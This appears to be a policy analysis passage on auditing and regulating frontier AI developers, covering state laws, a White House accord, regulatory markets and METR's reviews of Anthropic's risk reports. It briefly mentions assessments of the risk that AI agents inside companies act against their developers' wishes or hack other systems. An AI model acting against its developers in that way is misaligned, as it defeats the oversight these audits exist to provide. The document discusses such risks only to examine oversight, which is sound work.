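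SB 53 probably adds modest costs for the largest developers, because most already published frameworks and test results. The law is less than a year old, so there is little evidence of what companies have spent. Broader rules would cost more. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping costs down with periodic reports instead of a report for every release. They also warn that if a law attaches duties to risk assessments without requiring a minimum standard, companies may save money by doing fewer or weaker assessments.

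Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Some critics think large companies want regulation because it would hold back their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

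Sacks has a point about some of these measures. Anthropic can afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, and a long approval process could discourage investors from backing one. But the waiting period could hurt Anthropic too. If its best model were three months ahead of everyone else's, a 90-day wait could use up the lead. The government could also block training as a way to act against Anthropic, which has already been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

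OpenAI's record is also mixed. It opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. It may have changed its mind about the risks, or expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to influence them. Its motive does not settle whether the rules would make AI safer, so it is more useful to ask which companies a rule covers, what it would cost them and whether a public body could enforce it against the company that proposed it.

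### What the laws leave to the companies

Unlike voluntary promises, SB 53 and the RAISE Act legally require large developers to publish a framework and give a reason for changing it. If a developer lies about following its framework, the state can seek a fine. But companies still choose their own risk limits and most of their own tests.

California could fine a company for failing to meet its own standard, even if its safeguards are stronger than those of a competitor that complied. Suppose one company promises that its filters will stop 99% of dangerous requests, another promises 80%, and each receives 10,000 such requests. If the first company's filters stop only 97%, they let 300 through and the company has broken its framework. The second company's filters could let 2,000 through without breaking its framework.

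The AI Office could order the second company to improve its filters even if the company had not broken its own policy. The Office would first have to decide how many dangerous answers are too many, and no harmonised standard yet sets a limit.

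## Can outside auditors supply what companies and regulators lack?

Outside auditors can already check whether a company's public account of its AI matches its private records, but they are much less able to judge whether a model is safe, because few agreed tests exist. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's progress was speeding up more than its August risk report had conveyed, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. Six leading companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028.

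### What an auditor needs

A supermarket chain can't inspect the language model inside its hiring tool, and a regulator may not have the staff to do so. An auditor could study the developer's confidential records, test the model and tell the public whether the developer's claims are accurate. This would spare the developer from publishing its trade secrets and the regulator from hiring specialists for every check. In the US, a private body that a government licenses or designates for this work is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

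An auditor first needs a specific claim to check, such as that a model's filters stop 99% of a defined set of dangerous requests. The claim that a model "is safe" is too vague to audit. Kalkar and colleagues want each auditor to write down, before testing begins, the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence required, and to explain any later change. This would prevent auditors from quietly running several tests and reporting only the most flattering one.

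Access is harder to arrange, particularly for deployers, which depend on the developer for much of the information. When Michigan's state auditors examined the state unemployment agency's algorithm, the agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for the data. Credible and complete data did not arrive on time, which delayed the audits. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that auditors should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding files. They also suggest letting a neutral authority make binding decisions in disputes over access.

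Audits take time, and developers have sometimes demanded very fast ones. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which covered a single question, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The nuclear industry's inspectors spent roughly 100 person-weeks on each plant in 2011.

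Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them know each other. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the risk of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. They suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do. They also want teams with mixed expertise. An audit of the hiring tool, for example, would need someone who understands recruitment as well as someone who can test a language model.

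Letting developers pay their own auditors can undermine the audits. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh first report could cost it the remaining $8 million, while a lenient one would cost it nothing unless someone discovered the leniency. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund so that companies would not pay their auditors directly. If a company disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would choose another IVO to give a second opinion.

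### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no timetable until early December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

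| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
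| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls. They will write those standards themselves, and have agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls work as intended, even if they were designed to do little.

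The Accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

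The biggest gap in the developers' promise to undergo outside audits is that it doesn't say who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. A developer could also choose a narrow scope, so that a favourable report leaves out the most serious risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

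Schellman sells AI audits, so it would gain from rules that favour established audit firms. Another critic makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and says openly that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The gap they describe is still real, but their interest is a reason to look closely at the remedies they suggest. A formal accreditation requirement, for instance, could favour firms that can review paperwork over researchers who can test a model. Desai accepts that audits need both kinds of expertise.

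### State and federal audit laws

US legislators have gone further than the Accord in some places. The table shows the main laws and bills as of October 2026, based on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law or bill | Status | Audits of developers | Who decides which auditors qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
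| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | Voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, which can choose up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | No named body |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced, December 2025 | Voluntary | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year for frontier models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI |
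| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced, July 2026 | Twice a year for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

California will decide who can call themselves an independent verification organisation (IVO), but it doesn't require any company to hire one. To qualify, an applicant has to show the state that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could help a company find a good auditor, but a company that expects bad results can choose not to hire one.

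Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but no agency is responsible for approving auditors in advance. If a developer chose a weak auditor, the state might not discover this until it read the report. The audits also cover only catastrophic risks, which leaves out problems such as unfair hiring software.

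Connecticut's pilot could cover a product like the hiring tool, because it checks AI systems against standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the result to support their side in a civil lawsuit. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a bad audit more harmful. If an IVO wrongly approved the hiring tool, a rejected applicant would have to argue against an official-looking certificate as well as against the employer.

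The draft Great American AI Act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, small non-profits might refuse the work, because a claim over a $1 billion disaster would bankrupt them. But careless auditors would then have little to fear from the courts, so the threat of losing their licences would have to deter carelessness.

CAISI would license those auditors under the draft Act. The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a director, so it could struggle to judge them. Hiring private auditors reduces the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs someone who can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

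### Regulatory markets

In most IVO schemes, the auditor checks a company against requirements that someone else has set. Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, private regulators would write the detailed rules and tests themselves. The government would set the outcomes these must achieve, such as a limit on unfair rejections by hiring tools, and license the regulators whose methods seemed good enough. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

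Hadfield and Clark intend their system of private regulators to address both problems they see in AI regulation. Elected governments would still make the political choices, and the private regulators would supply the technical detail that governments lack. Competition would also give them a reason to find cheaper and better ways to check AI. For example, one regulator might develop software that monitors a hiring tool continuously while another still sent inspectors once a year.

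One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. If one regulator's tests cost a developer $5 million a year and another's cost $1 million, the second will attract more customers, and the first may have to relax its rules to stay in business. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor the results and revoke the licences of regulators that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

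That could work for hiring tools, which assess thousands of applicants a month. An official could compare the results of each regulator's clients and see fairly quickly which regulator was too lenient. It would work much less well for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of a lenient one has twice that chance. If each regulator had ten clients, the strict one would have about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe and the lenient one about 82%, so the government would most likely see no catastrophes under either.

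For such risks, the government would have to judge a regulator by its methods instead of its results, which would require the technical knowledge that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. It could also assign a regulator to each company, which would stop companies from shopping around but remove much of the competition among regulators. US nuclear operators can't shop around, because only one industry body inspects them.

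### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what a skilled auditor with inside access can do. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, vague questions and framing. Small samples can mislead. For example, if none of 20 surveyed researchers said that AI could replace a colleague, the true share who thought so could still be as high as 14%.

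METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This became the main issue in Anthropic's next report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets one of its thresholds at double the normal pace.

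*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read both versions and found the private one less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

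Anthropic's best estimate really was below two, so its public statement was not necessarily false. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. Only someone who could compare the two versions could point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

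METR's broader assessment, published on the same day in November, tried to measure the pace of progress. Its staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives the results reported by Bot Mutiny.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
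|---|---|
| Main calculation, using Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same calculation with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's main calculation of Anthropic's progress had to rely partly on the company's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. These explanations have opposite implications, and the published figures don't show which is right.

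METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the guess is right, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help, compared with 1.9 times on the main estimate.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but experts outside the two organisations can't see the redacted parts.

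An earlier exercise had fewer problems with secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pace of research may be a more sensitive subject, since competitors would like to know the details of how a company is speeding up.

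### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff who make them, whereas an ordinary outside evaluator may get a finished model for a few days.

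Anthropic has started by giving six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but gets free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less clearly independent. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that is at least $400 million a year, or 40 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. That money could train many of the evaluators the field lacks. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and that work may be easier to sell if customers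 trust the models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, or a settled way to fund them.

In September, more than 100 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, a condition that a large consulting firm could find hard to meet. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more evaluation work.

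The most contentious issue is publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to redact sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the November assessment, for example, METR published its main conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

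The open letter might not have prevented this, because it accepts redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, and a company could argue that its research methods qualify. A better solution may be to give different readers different versions. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to a public oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company needed to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the auditor examined, found and could not assess. Anthropic could then keep its methods from competitors while an official checked whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusion.

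Companies can also limit what auditors look at, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator that depends on invitations has little choice about such terms, because the company may not invite it back if it refuses them or publishes something embarrassing. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost early access to some of Anthropic's models in September.

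### Can audits be reliable before testing standards exist?

Outside auditors can answer some questions with access and care, even without an agreed test of an AI system. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could find out whether the company gave its new models the risk tiers it had promised, which outsiders have been unable to establish. An auditor could also check whether safeguards were running on the day of a launch, or whether a company had left unfavourable results out of its report. METR did this kind of work when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's report.

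Auditors can also judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR did in May. This takes expertise, and experts may disagree, but they can publish their reasons for others to examine.

Audits are least reliable when they have to predict how a model will behave. Suppose two auditors test the same filters. One uses a standard list of dangerous requests and finds that the filters stop 99% of them. The other spends a week rewording the requests and finds that they stop only 80%. Both auditors are honest, and the developer will naturally prefer to hire the first. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has made a similar point, according to EconoTimes, which reports her view that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. (Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about becoming one of its evaluators.)

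METR, a more skilled auditor, had the same difficulty. Anthropic's threshold was a factor of two, and METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not establish whether the true figure was above or below the threshold. That result is still useful, because it gives the public a reason not to put much weight on confident claims in either direction. But a law that attached a fine or a ban to the threshold would need a better measurement.

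Waiting for good tests before starting any audits could delay them for a long time, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Audits can also help improve the tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that IVOs share anonymous results about which methods work and how systems tend to fail, and standards bodies could use these to write better tests.

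The order in which governments introduce the requirements matters, though. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal AI rules on OpenAI's website for presenting audits and other duties as a simple list, when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Rules about the auditors can come first because they don't depend on new science, while pass marks for models would have to come later. A government can already require auditors to disclose their clients, the scope of their work and anything the company refused to show them. AEF-1, a standard for the terms of AI evaluations, covers some of these disclosures, and METR's early 2026 report was among the first to use it.

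Some testing may also have to stay with governments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside independent audits, partly because governments' sensitive data and expertise would be especially valuable. A private auditor could not easily run a test based on classified information about weapons. Microsoft builds and sells AI itself and did not sign the White House Accord.

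Better tests would not solve every problem with audits. New York City gave auditors an exact formula for measuring bias in hiring software, but most of the employers that researchers checked still published nothing, because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Boeing's own engineers had the skill and access to find the flaw in the 737 MAX, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. The Illinois law avoids New York's problem if it is clear which developers are large enough to be covered. How well it avoids Boeing's problem will depend on what the state accepts as "financially independent" when the first audits begin in 2028.
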